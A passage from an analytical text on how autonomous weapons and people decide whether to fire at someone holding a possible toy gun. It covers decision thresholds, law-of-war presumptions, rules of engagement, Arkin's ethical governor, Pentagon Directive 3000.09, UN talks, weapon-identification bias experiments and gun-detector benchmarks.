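A probability does not settle what to do. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, C_false the harm done by acting against a harmless person, and C_miss the harm done by holding back from a real attacker. To keep the sum simple, assume that acting against a real attacker prevents all the harm, and that holding back from a harmless person costs nothing. Acting then has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding back has one of p × C_miss. Acting does less expected harm when

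p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold. As an example, C_false could be 1,000 for the death of a harmless person. If a miss would also result in a death, C_miss is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss would result only in the loss of a machine, C_miss might be 10, and the threshold rises to 1,000 / 1,010, or about 0.99.

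In the invented example, one alarm gives a probability of 0.9%, too low to justify shooting whether a person or only a robot is at risk. Two independent alarms raise it to 47%, just short of the threshold for a person at risk. A third raises it to 98.8%, which is high enough for a guard whose own life is at stake but still slightly too low when only a robot is at risk.

This supports Arkin's main argument for robots, that a machine need not shoot to protect itself. But it holds only if the designer gives the machine's survival a low value. If an army assigned an expensive robot a value of 1,000, the threshold would fall back to 0.5 even without fear or instinct.

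The argument for holding fire fails when other people are at risk. If the robot is guarding a soldier, C_miss is 1,000 again. If it is guarding a classroom in which a gunman might kill five people, C_miss is 5,000 and the threshold is about 0.17, well below the threshold for a lone guard defending himself. The same reasoning therefore makes a robot slow to shoot on an empty road and quick to shoot in a school, where toy guns are also more likely to turn up.

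The rule so far leaves out a third choice, which is to wait and look again. In the 47% case with a person at risk, holding back for good has an expected harm of 470 and shooting has an expected harm of 530. If five more seconds would show for certain whether the gun was real, and a real attacker would do an expected harm of 100 in that time, waiting has an expected harm of only 47. If a real attacker would kill someone within the five seconds, waiting has an expected harm of 470 and gains nothing over holding back. It also gains nothing if the extra seconds give only more views of a perfect replica.

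Milder actions have lower thresholds. If the harm of asking a person to check the picture is 1 when the alarm is false, and the harm of a miss is 1,000, a probability of 0.1% is enough to justify the check. A single alarm at 0.9% would justify human review but not a shot. Sending armed officers to the scene requires a higher probability than human review, because C_false must then include the chance of a shooting.

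Many philosophers and lawyers would object to this calculation because killing a child wrongs that child, and benefits elsewhere do not cancel the wrong. Making C_false very large would respect the objection, but the threshold would then approach 1, and nobody could ever defend anyone because certainty is never available. The calculation could instead be used only to set policy in advance, alongside absolute prohibitions such as the ban on attacking people known to be civilians. That seems more workable, but it doesn't settle what "known" requires, and the written rules differ on this.

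### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to directly answering how to act in doubt. It requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. A robot or drone still has to judge from what it perceives whether someone is a civilian, but when that is in doubt, the default is not to attack.

The mother and her children are plainly not members of an army, but the soldier may wonder whether they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), extends the presumption of civilian status to this question, so that in case of doubt a civilian's conduct does not count as participation. On that reading, the children are presumed both to be civilians and not to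 be taking part.

The article does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. If any doubt were enough, a soldier could hardly ever fire at someone out of uniform. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The first condition lowers the threshold from near-certainty, and the second brings C_miss into the law. Because a robot on its own has no troops to protect, a commander who sends one should have less room under the second condition to set the presumption aside.

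The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and the Pentagon used to deny in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it amended the manual to require commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The phrase "information available" leaves open whether a detector's label counts as information, and how good the detector has to be.

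A person can hesitate without having planned to, but a designer who wants a machine to apply the presumption has to decide in advance how much doubt should stop an attack. The designer also has to make sure the detector passes on its uncertainty along with the label "armed".

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

A soldier under attack usually starts from rules of engagement rather than the definition of a civilian. American forces follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, and more detailed rules for each operation. If commanders have declared an enemy force hostile, soldiers may attack its members once they have identified them. Against anyone else, a unit may defend itself in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

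A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or people and property that the rules protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force". Under the rules, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", so a soldier need not wait until someone starts to pull a trigger. The soldier must consider all the facts and circumstances known at the time.

"Hostile act" would be the easier term for a machine to apply, because a muzzle flash or an incoming round is a physical event. The word "demonstrated" ties hostile intent to outward behaviour, even though intent is a state of mind. Pointing a rifle at a soldier is about as clear a demonstration as possible, but pointing a toy rifle at him looks the same. Heller's argument that lawfulness often depends on conduct and not on motive does not help here, because the observer has misread the conduct itself.

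The default also protects people less than Article 50 does. Self-defence gives the unit no authority to shoot without a hostile act or hostile intent. But once a commander judges that hostile intent is present, he has both a right and an obligation to defend his unit, and the definition contains no separate presumption in favour of a person whose intent is unclear. The unit should give a warning first when time and circumstances permit. This corresponds to the third choice in the calculation and depends on the same estimate of how much harm a few seconds' delay could allow.

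The reference to property is a problem for Arkin's argument. A robot belongs to the armed forces, so shooting at one may well count as a hostile act or as a threat to protected property. Unless its operators adopt a stricter rule, a robot that followed the ordinary definitions might be authorised to defend itself with more force than its low value justifies.

### The reasonable officer

The leading American case on police force, *Graham v. Connor* (1989), arose after police mistook a diabetic man's insulin reaction for drunkenness. Dethorne Graham felt the reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue, hurried out and got back into the car. A police officer, Connor, found this suspicious and stopped them. The friend explained that Graham was having a "sugar reaction", but backup officers thought he was drunk and handcuffed him. Graham suffered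 a broken foot and other injuries during the encounter.

The Supreme Court held that force must be "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Judges consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting arrest or trying to escape. In an earlier case, *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Court ruled that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect unless they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury.

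For a programmer, the important words are "immediate threat" and "reasonable". The Court said in *Graham* that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", and it has also declined to express probable cause as a percentage. But a machine needs a number somewhere, so its designer would have to choose one.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, examined what such programming would involve in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016). He allowed that a robot might learn to recognise a gesture such as raised hands, but the legal standards also require it to judge whether a person threatens someone, whether force is necessary to stop that person, and how much force is proportionate. Asaro concluded that researchers should stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against people, at least until there were laws and ethical codes to govern them.

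His pessimism about the first of these judgements is easy to understand, because an "immediate threat" has three parts: the object must be capable of causing harm, the person must be in a position to use it, and he must be about to do so. A detector addresses only some of the first part, because it can recognise the shape of a gun but not whether the object can cause harm. Vision-language models can attempt the rest, so Asaro's argument no longer rests on machines being unable to address these questions at all. It still has to be shown that the models' answers are reliable enough for the threshold in question.

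The *Graham* test is also a poor source of defaults, because judges use it afterwards to decide whether an officer's action was within the range of reasonable responses. That range includes some mistakes about toy guns, and an officer in doubt cannot use the test to choose between shooting and holding fire. Judges allow this range partly because officers make split-second decisions in tense and dangerous situations. That is a reason for leniency towards a frightened person, but hardly towards a machine whose makers had months to choose its threshold.

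In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Court unanimously rejected a lower court's approach of looking only at the moment when the officer was in danger. It required courts to consider all the circumstances, including earlier events. A robot that judged each video frame separately would repeat the lower court's mistake.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin set out to build such rules into a weapon. He described the design with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out, and it can block a lethal action.

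Software first turns the robot's perceptions and proposed action into logical statements, which the governor checks against two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war, and violating any one of them blocks the shot. The governor also checks obligations, which come from the rules of engagement, and at least one must call for force. If the action passes both checks, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and property and looks for a weapon and firing position that would reduce it. It withholds permission to fire unless every stage succeeds, and an operator who overrides it must accept responsibility.

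This default is stricter than anything in the rules of engagement, because the robot may shoot only if it has a reason to and no reason not to. Arkin and his colleagues showed how it would work in a simulation based on a 2006 episode in which US forces in Afghanistan held their fire when Taliban fighters gathered for a funeral. The simulated drone finds fighters in a cemetery, but a prohibition on attacks near cultural sites stops it from firing.

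The demonstration shows that the logic can restrain a weapon, but it involved a cemetery, which someone can mark on a map before the mission. A game of soldiers can't be mapped in advance, so in the toy-gun scene the governor would depend on perception, which is the weakness that Sharkey and Briggs pointed out.

A governor could handle doubt better if the perception system gave it probabilities instead of unqualified statements. When only the robot was at risk, the governor could require a probability of 0.99 that a gun was real before allowing the robot to fire, and send it for another look if the figure was lower. This would work only if the probabilities were accurate. If the detector gave perfect replicas a score of 0.995 and the governor treated that score as the probability that they were real, the robot would pass its ethical checks and shoot.

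### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The directive does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

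Most of the directive applies before a weapon reaches the field. According to the Pentagon's DoD ManTech notice, senior officials must by default review such a weapon before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing that every weapon undergoes. The 2023 text also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, the same two quantities used in the threshold calculation. A weapon that cannot stay within the limits its commander intended must break off the engagement or request an operator's input. This rule is useful, but a machine that has mistaken a toy for a rifle will not detect that it has left those limits.

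One exemption bears on the claim that robots can wait. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that the directive's 2023 version exempts certain systems that defend unmanned vehicles, provided an operator supervises them and they target equipment and not people. This makes it easier to field a machine that shoots to protect another machine. The exemption fits the arithmetic, because C_false is low when the target is an empty drone. But the system still has to recognise whether a target is only "materiel", the military term for equipment, and a mistake is serious if someone is inside.

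The public can see little of how the reviews work. DefenseScoop found in 2023 that Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had been reviewed. Congress gets somewhat more information. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an enacted law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under the directive within 30 days. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

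Provisions of the 2023 directive may not last. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, and asked what would offset them if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

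CSIS wants the definition of a weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or munition that does the damage. This would help in cases involving toy guns, because the software is where a toy gets mistaken for a real gun, and a review of the missile alone would miss that error.

In the same month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law and say more about what it requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Over time, this could provide a count of how often these weapons are wrong in use, which is badly needed for the threshold calculation.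 But people would have to notice the errors, and they may record a dead child beside a burnt toy as a fighter. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check the systems under realistic conditions, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

Some limits come from software suppliers. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Under such a contract, the protection of a child with a toy gun would depend on the law and the Pentagon's own policies, neither of which defines how much doubt should prevent an attack.

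### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The convention's group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 discussing the possible elements of an instrument, according to a United Nations transcript.

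The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus among the 128 member states. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented consensus. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

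The wording changed in a small but important way on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a draft at about two in the morning still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

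The main legal dispute is whether existing law is enough. Russia holds that it already governs these weapons, and in one sense this is plainly right, because an army bound by Article 50 is still bound by it when it sends a machine. Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting. The toy-gun case supports them on one point. Article 50 sets out what an attacker must do when in doubt, but ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A commander who has never seen the children cannot be in doubt about them, so their protection depends on the threshold someone set before launch.

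## Experiments on people: telling guns from toys, tools and phones

Soldiers, guards and police officers also have thresholds, although nobody sets them in advance. Since 2001, psychologists have studied how people make such judgements by showing them guns and harmless objects for a fraction of a second and counting their mistakes. Most participants were students who pressed buttons and risked nothing if they were wrong.

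### A face, then a gun or a tool

The psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001. *The Weapons Identification Task* (Rivers, 2017) describes the standard version. A Black or White face appears on a screen for 200 milliseconds. A gun or a hand tool replaces it for another 200 milliseconds, and then a pattern covers the object until the participant presses a key for "gun" or "tool". Payne's participants recognised guns faster and mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a White one.

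In later versions, experimenters told participants to ignore the faces and paired every face with every object equally often. Because the faces did not predict the objects, any difference in people's errors after Black and White faces must have come from expectations they already had.

The effect is large for the field. Thiem, Neel and Simpson (2019), in *Are Black Women and Girls Associated With Danger?*, cite Rivers's pooled estimate from published experiments, a partial eta squared of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.27). Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in people's answers that an effect explains, excluding what other effects explain. Psychologists usually treat 0.06 as medium-sized. Rivers found no evidence that journals had favoured positive results. Laukenmann, who wrote a dissertation on the task, says the effect replicates reliably, but that psychologists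 still debate its cause.

### Shoot or don't shoot

*The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) used a video game in which a man held the object, whereas nobody holds the gun in Payne's task. The game showed photographs of places such as parks, stations and pavements, where a young man suddenly appeared with a pistol, a revolver, a drinks can, a camera, a phone or a wallet. Players pressed one button to shoot him and another to spare him. Half of the 80 men they faced were armed, and half were Black.

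A player won 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one, but lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for sparing an armed one. Compared with the right answer, a false alarm left a player 25 points worse off and a miss 50. By the threshold formula, a player trying to maximise points should have shot whenever the probability of a gun was above 25 / (25 + 50), or one in three. The scoring encouraged players to shoot when in doubt, but gave them no reason to treat Black and White men differently.

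In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to answer and made mistakes on about 4% of trials. They shot armed Black men about 10 milliseconds sooner than armed White men, and took about 11 milliseconds longer to spare unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. In the second experiment, the limit was 630 milliseconds, and the 39 students whose results counted made mistakes on about 12% of trials. On average, they shot 3.3 of every 20 unarmed Black men and 2.4 of every 20 unarmed White men. They spared an average of 1.5 of every 20 armed Black men and 2.5 of every 20 armed White men.

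These averages leave out six photographs that an unusual number of players got wrong. In one, more than 90% of players shot an unarmed Black man. The researchers noticed a potentially misleading detail in each of the six, such as a stripe on one man's shorts that could look like a gun because of where his arm was. When they included the six photographs, the racial difference in shooting unarmed men was no longer statistically significant, although their other results held. A detail that looks like a gun can therefore cause far more errors than race does on average.

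Correll and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible reasons for the errors. Players might have been worse at telling guns from phones when a Black man held them, or they might have needed less evidence before shooting him. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures how well players told armed men from unarmed men. It is the distance, in standard deviations, between how threatening the average armed man and the average unarmed man seem. The statistic c measures how much evidence players needed before shooting. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means that the player leans towards shooting.

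The players told guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black (d′ = 2.48) or White (d′ = 2.47). But their threshold, c, was lower for Black men (−0.24) than for White men (0.03). With a d′ of 2.48 and a neutral threshold (c = 0), a player would make about 11% errors of each kind. Lowering the threshold to −0.24 produces about 16% false alarms and 7% misses, close to the players' actual error rates for Black men.

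Dislike of Black people does not seem to explain the lower threshold. In a third experiment, the bias was related to how strongly students thought American culture stereotyped Black people as violent, but not to their own prejudice. In a fourth, Black and White members of the public showed equal bias. *Priors and prejudice*, a 2024 review, cites a meta-analysis that supports the pattern in response times, in which players were quicker to shoot armed Black men and slower to spare unarmed ones.

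### Five-year-old faces

Andrew Todd, Kelsey Thiem and Rebecca Neel came closest to testing the toy-gun case in a laboratory, in *Does Seeing Faces of Young Black Boys Facilitate the Identification of Threatening Stimuli?* (2016). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Faces of Black Children as Young as Five Evoke Negative Biases*, they showed 64 White students the face of a Black or White five-year-old boy, followed by either a gun or a toy such as a rattle. The students mistook toys for weapons more often after a Black boy's face, and guns for toys more often after a White boy's face. When 131 other students saw the faces of men and boys before guns and tools, the racial bias was as strong for boys as for men.

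In this experiment, a small child's face was not enough to remove the association between Black men and weapons. The experiment did not test toy guns, since a rattle looks little like a pistol.

Thiem and colleagues give detailed error rates for a version of the experiment that used tools. They tested 128 White students, who each judged 576 objects after seeing faces of adults and of children aged about five.

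| Face shown first | Tools called guns | Guns called tools |
|---|---|---|
| Black man | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| White man | 10.7% | 12.9% |
| Black boy | 13.2% | 10.6% |
| White boy | 10.8% | 13.4% |

The results for women and girls were very similar. Seeing a child instead of an adult made almost no difference to how often students called a tool a gun. Students did recognise guns slightly faster after adult faces, and the racial bias in response times was somewhat weaker after children's faces.

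Thiem and colleagues also estimated how often the object determined the answer. Their measure of this, called control, is the probability of answering "gun" to a gun minus the probability of answering "gun" to a tool. After a Black boy's face, this is 89.4% minus 13.2%, or 76.2%. The method assumes that something other than the object determined the remaining 23.8% of answers. Since students called 13.2% of tools guns, they must have leaned towards "gun" in 13.2 / 23.8 of those cases, or about 55%. The same calculation gives about 45% after a White boy's face, with the same level of control. On this account, the students saw the objects equally well after either face, and race affected only their answers when they had not seen enough to tell.

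The experiments show only that a young face does not automatically prevent hasty errors. They do not show that people ignore a child's age when they judge a threat, because the experimenters had told the students to disregard the faces, and the faces were in fact uninformative. In a playground, a child's age is good evidence that a gun-shaped object is a toy, and someone with a few seconds to think may well use it.

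Directing people's attention to age reduces the racial bias. In *Category Salience and Racial Bias in Weapon Identification*, Todd, Johnson and colleagues (2021) had 143 students sort photographs of men and boys by race or by age before the task. Those who sorted by race then mistook 14.1% of tools for guns after Black faces and 8.5% after White faces. For those who sorted by age, the figures were 12.4% and 11.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect size for racial bias (partial eta squared) was 0.44 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. Over six experiments, attending to age weakened the bias but did not eliminate it, and attending to the colour of a dot on each face had a similar effect. *Emotion Expression Salience and Racially Biased Weapon Identification* also found less racial bias in students' initial leaning when emotion stood out instead of race.

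Sorting faces by age instead of race spread the errors more evenly between Black and White faces but did not make them rarer. Averaged over both, the students who sorted by race mistook 11.3% of tools for guns, and those who sorted by age mistook 12.0%. A warning about race may even make the bias worse, since *Best laid plans* (2002) found that calling attention to race strengthened the stereotype's influence even when participants were trying to avoid it.

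### Dangerous places and dispatchers' messages

The mother's shout and the children's laughter are context cues that should reassure an observer. Experimenters have mostly studied cues that suggest danger. In *Dangerous enough*, Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010) had 55 students play the shooting game twice, with a limit of 630 milliseconds for each response. In one round the men appeared in ordinary places such as parks and train stations, and in the other they appeared among graffiti, rubbish skips and run-down buildings. Another group of students had rated the first set of backgrounds 3.3 for danger on a nine-point scale and the second set 6.3. A separate test had confirmed that objects were about equally easy to spot in both.

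In the ordinary places, the students shot 16.0% of unarmed Black men and 13.4% of unarmed White men, and failed to shoot 9.6% of armed Black men and 14.0% of armed White men. In the dangerous-looking places, the racial difference almost disappeared, mainly because the students became more ready to shoot White men. They shot 14.9% of unarmed White men and failed to shoot 11.2% of armed ones. Their readiness to shoot Black men hardly changed. Correll and colleagues concluded that one strong sign of danger is enough to put people on the defensive, and that a second adds little.

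The students told guns from phones equally well against both backgrounds. The graffiti changed only how much evidence they wanted before shooting. With graffiti in the background, they shot about three more of every hundred armed White men and about 1.5 more of every hundred unarmed ones.

In the game this adjustment was unjustified, because armed men were no more common among the graffiti than in the parks. Some adjustment would be right in a place where armed people really are more common. Whether a cue improves or worsens a judgement therefore depends on how accurate the observer's belief about what it signals is. Correll and colleagues did not test whether signs of safety, such as a swing or a birthday cake, would make people slower to shoot, an experiment that would have been more useful for the toy-gun case.

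A dispatcher's message can have the same effect as a background. Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, studied these messages after learning that officers had received wrong information before one of them shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol. In *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, he randomly assigned 306 serving officers to hear different versions of a recorded call and then respond to a video of the scene with a laser gun. An article reposted on dagblog reports that the officers came from 18 agencies in two states and that all heard about a "possible trespass in progress". Taylor varied what the dispatcher then said about the object the suspect was holding.

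The officers relied heavily on the dispatcher's message when they could not tell whether the suspect was armed. *Police shooting linked to inaccurate dispatched information* (2020), a university press release, links wrong information about a weapon to shooting errors, especially shootings of unarmed people. Christopher Forepaugh found something similar in the simulations for his thesis, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (2020). The threat conveyed in the dispatcher's message affected the decision more than the suspect's race did.

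Relying on a dispatcher is often sensible, since the caller has usually been watching for longer than the officer. The danger is that the officer counts the same mistake twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a hundred such calls involves a real gun, and that a report of a gun is 20 times as likely when the gun is real. The report raises the probability of a real gun from 1% to about 17%. The officer then arrives and sees a gun-shaped object. If this sight were independent of the report and six times as likely with a real gun, the probability would rise to about 55%, just above the 50% threshold for someone whose own life is at risk.

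But if the caller saw a convincing toy, the officer is now looking at the same toy. In nearly every false report of this kind, the object will also look like a gun to the officer, so the second sighting adds almost no information and the probability stays near 17%. The officer may feel that two witnesses agree, when both have mistaken the same toy for a gun. A machine that received the dispatcher's message along with its own camera picture could make the same error. Both can guard against it by asking what the caller saw, and whether anything besides the object's shape suggested a real gun.

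### Police officers and more realistic simulators

Police training seems to help in some respects. When police officers and members of the public played the shooting game, the public set a lower threshold for shooting Black men, but the officers did not. The researchers suggested that training may not speed up responses to an unarmed Black man or an armed White man, the combinations that contradict the stereotype, but that it does affect the final decision. Sadler, Correll and colleagues also found, in *The World Is Not Black and White*, that officers, like students, showed anti-Black bias in their response times. An officer can therefore share the public's expectation without acting on it, provided there is enough time to overrule it.

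James, James and Vila (2016), in *Reverse Racism Effect*, tested 80 patrol officers in a highly realistic simulator and found a different pattern. The officers showed clear implicit bias against Black suspects, but they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones, and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones. James and colleagues argued that this challenges the assumption that implicit bias affects what police do in deadly encounters.

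The simulator study shows that we can't predict an officer's behaviour in a realistic scene from a test of implicit bias. It is weaker evidence about behaviour on patrol. Officers in a simulator know that researchers are recording them and may take special care with Black suspects that they might not take when really frightened. The simulator also gave them a developing situation to interpret, while the video game gave players one still picture and a fraction of a second to respond. The bias may be stronger when people have little other information.

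Researchers can test that explanation by varying what suspects do. *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, by Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, used scenarios that included traffic stops by day and by night, each with a compliant and a noncompliant version. These scenarios are closer to the mother's scene than the video game is, because the officer can use the person's behaviour as well as the object.

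### Haste, expectation or eyesight

Time pressure explains most of the errors in the shooting game. With 850 milliseconds to answer, students had a d′ of about 3.3 and made mistakes on about 4% of trials. With 630 milliseconds, d′ fell to about 2.5 and the error rate tripled. The two groups were different people playing for different rewards, but they saw the same photographs. *Best laid plans* found that time pressure also increased the influence of stereotypes by weakening people's ability to tell the objects apart. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* explains that when people have more time, the bias tends to move from errors to response times, so they answer correctly but take longer when the man is unarmed and Black.

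People's expectations mostly determine which errors they make. Race moved the threshold in the first shooting experiments and graffiti moved it in the later one, but neither changed d′, the measure of how well people tell guns from other objects. Poor eyesight would have lowered d′, and it better explains errors on individual photographs, such as the one with the striped shorts, where the picture itself was misleading.

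Psychologists disagree about whether expectation biases people before they see an object or while they are looking at it, which affects how much waiting would help. In the diffusion model, a person starts somewhere between "gun" and "tool" and collects evidence until there is enough to choose one. Todd and colleagues found that a Black face mainly moved the starting point towards "gun" before the object appeared. A person can overcome a biased starting point by collecting more evidence. But in the shooting game, where the man and the object appear together, other researchers found that race changed the evidence people took from the picture. More time helps less in that case, because each new look is biased in the same direction.

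The games do not measure how often people make such mistakes on the street. Half of the men in the shooting game were armed, a far higher share than in almost any real place. With 630 milliseconds to respond, students shot about 90% of armed men and 14% of unarmed ones, so about 86% of their shots were correct. If they had kept those error rates in a place where only one man in a hundred was armed, about 6% of their shots would have been correct. They would presumably have become more cautious once they noticed how rare guns were, but the game did not test this.

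Players in the shooting game could not step behind a wall, shout a warning or wait for a better view. In the faster version, a player who took too long lost 50 points, more than the penalty for shooting an unarmed man or for sparing an armed one. The researchers had good reason to penalise delay, since they wanted answers they could count, but the rule discouraged the hesitation that could save a child with a toy gun.

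The experiments did not include toy guns, which is their most important omission for the toy-gun case. The harmless objects were cans, phones, wallets, cameras, tools and rattles, all of which a person can recognise with a slightly longer look. Another 220 milliseconds cut the students' errors by about two-thirds, but extra time would not have helped them tell a perfect replica from a real gun.

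## Tests of software: from spotting guns to interpreting scenes

Researchers test software much as they test people, by showing it pictures of guns and harmless objects and counting its mistakes. Software doesn't get frightened, and it can process a picture several times in the 630 milliseconds that the students had to answer. But it learned what a gun looks like from pictures, and those pictures largely determine which mistakes it makes.

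### How a gun detector works

A detector first marks rectangles, called boxes, that might contain a gun and gives each one a confidence score. Some early designs cut the picture into about 10,000 overlapping windows and classified them one at a time, which was too slow for live video. Newer ones, such as the widely used YOLO family, process the whole picture once and produce all the boxes and scores together. The software then discards boxes that score below the threshold and reports the rest.

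Testers compare each reported box with one that a person drew around the gun. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly count the gun as found if the result is at least 0.5. Recall is the share of real guns that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Raising the detector's confidence threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Average precision combines the two over all confidence thresholds, and a perfect detector would score 100.

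A working system often adds further checks. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera that runs its gun detector only when something in the scene moves. If the detector finds a gun, the camera tracks the object while a second program, a classifier, repeatedly labels it "gun" or "not gun". After more than three "gun" results, the camera sends a cropped picture to a server, where a larger classifier checks it again.

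In a test on 998 pictures of guns and 980 of other things, the larger classifier recognised 99.7% of the guns and mistook about 40 of the other objects for guns. Because real guns are rare in most places, most alarms would be false even at this 4% error rate. Qi and colleagues call the remaining errors "very hard cases" and say the problem is unsolved.

They reduced their false alarms partly by using objects that their own cameras had mistaken for guns as training examples of "not gun". *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) reports that one version of its classifier missed 206 of 304 pistols and raised 11 false alarms, most of which included a patch of white background. Most of the training pictures showed pistols against white, so the software had learned to treat the background as part of the pistol.

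The alternative is to make the detector stricter, but it can then miss many more guns. *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (Grega, Matiolański and colleagues, 2016) presents a version of a firearm detector with almost no false alarms. *Gun Detection in Surveillance Videos using Deep Neural Networks* (Lim, Al Jobayer and colleagues) reports that this tuning reduced the share of guns the detector found from 95% to 35%.

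### Small guns, and replicas that count as guns

Pistols are often tiny in security camera footage. In *CCTV-Gun*, Li, Yellapragada and colleagues measured handguns in pictures from three sources. In real footage of robberies and shootings, the average handgun was 16 pixels in size and the average person 79. The hand often covers the grip, so only the barrel shows, as a thin rectangle with no visible texture. At that size, a phone or a torch may look much the same.

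Li and colleagues trained five detectors and tested them on each source of footage separately. On clear, staged footage from Monash University in Malaysia, the best detector had an average precision of 91.7. On staged pictures that also contained objects resembling handguns, such as phones, the best score was 73.8. On real crime footage the best score was 57.4, falling to 44.1 when something partly hid the gun. The results for similar objects and partly hidden guns are rough, because they come from only 29 and 34 pictures respectively.

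The detectors did far worse when the training and test pictures came from different places. After training only on the two staged sources, none scored above 11.7 on the real crime footage. A detector can therefore do very well in its developers' tests and still fail in a new building with a different camera.

A better camera would help with phones and torches but not with a realistic toy, and the training pictures may make the problem with toys worse. For the Monash footage, Lim and colleagues filmed people acting out scenes with a black replica pistol, which they labelled as a gun. A detector trained on these pictures learns to classify replicas as guns, and a test that uses them counts flagging the replica as a correct detection and failing to flag it as a miss.

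This was a sensible way to make training data, since it would be unsafe to have students wave real pistols in a car park. But the Monash pictures are also in Li's benchmark and in two studies of body pose. High scores on them show that software can recognise the shape of a gun, but not that it can tell real guns from replicas, because the labels don't separate the two.

Other collections leave out harmless objects almost entirely. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) uses 15,251 pictures, all of which fall into three classes of weapon. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) has classes for guns, knives and blunt objects but none for toys. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) does better, because its training pictures include harmless hand-held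 objects and the training penalises the detector for flagging them. It puts all weapons into a single class, on the grounds that the presence of a weapon matters and its type does not. Treating pistols and rifles alike is reasonable, since both should raise the alarm, but the difference between a pistol and a toy matters a great deal.

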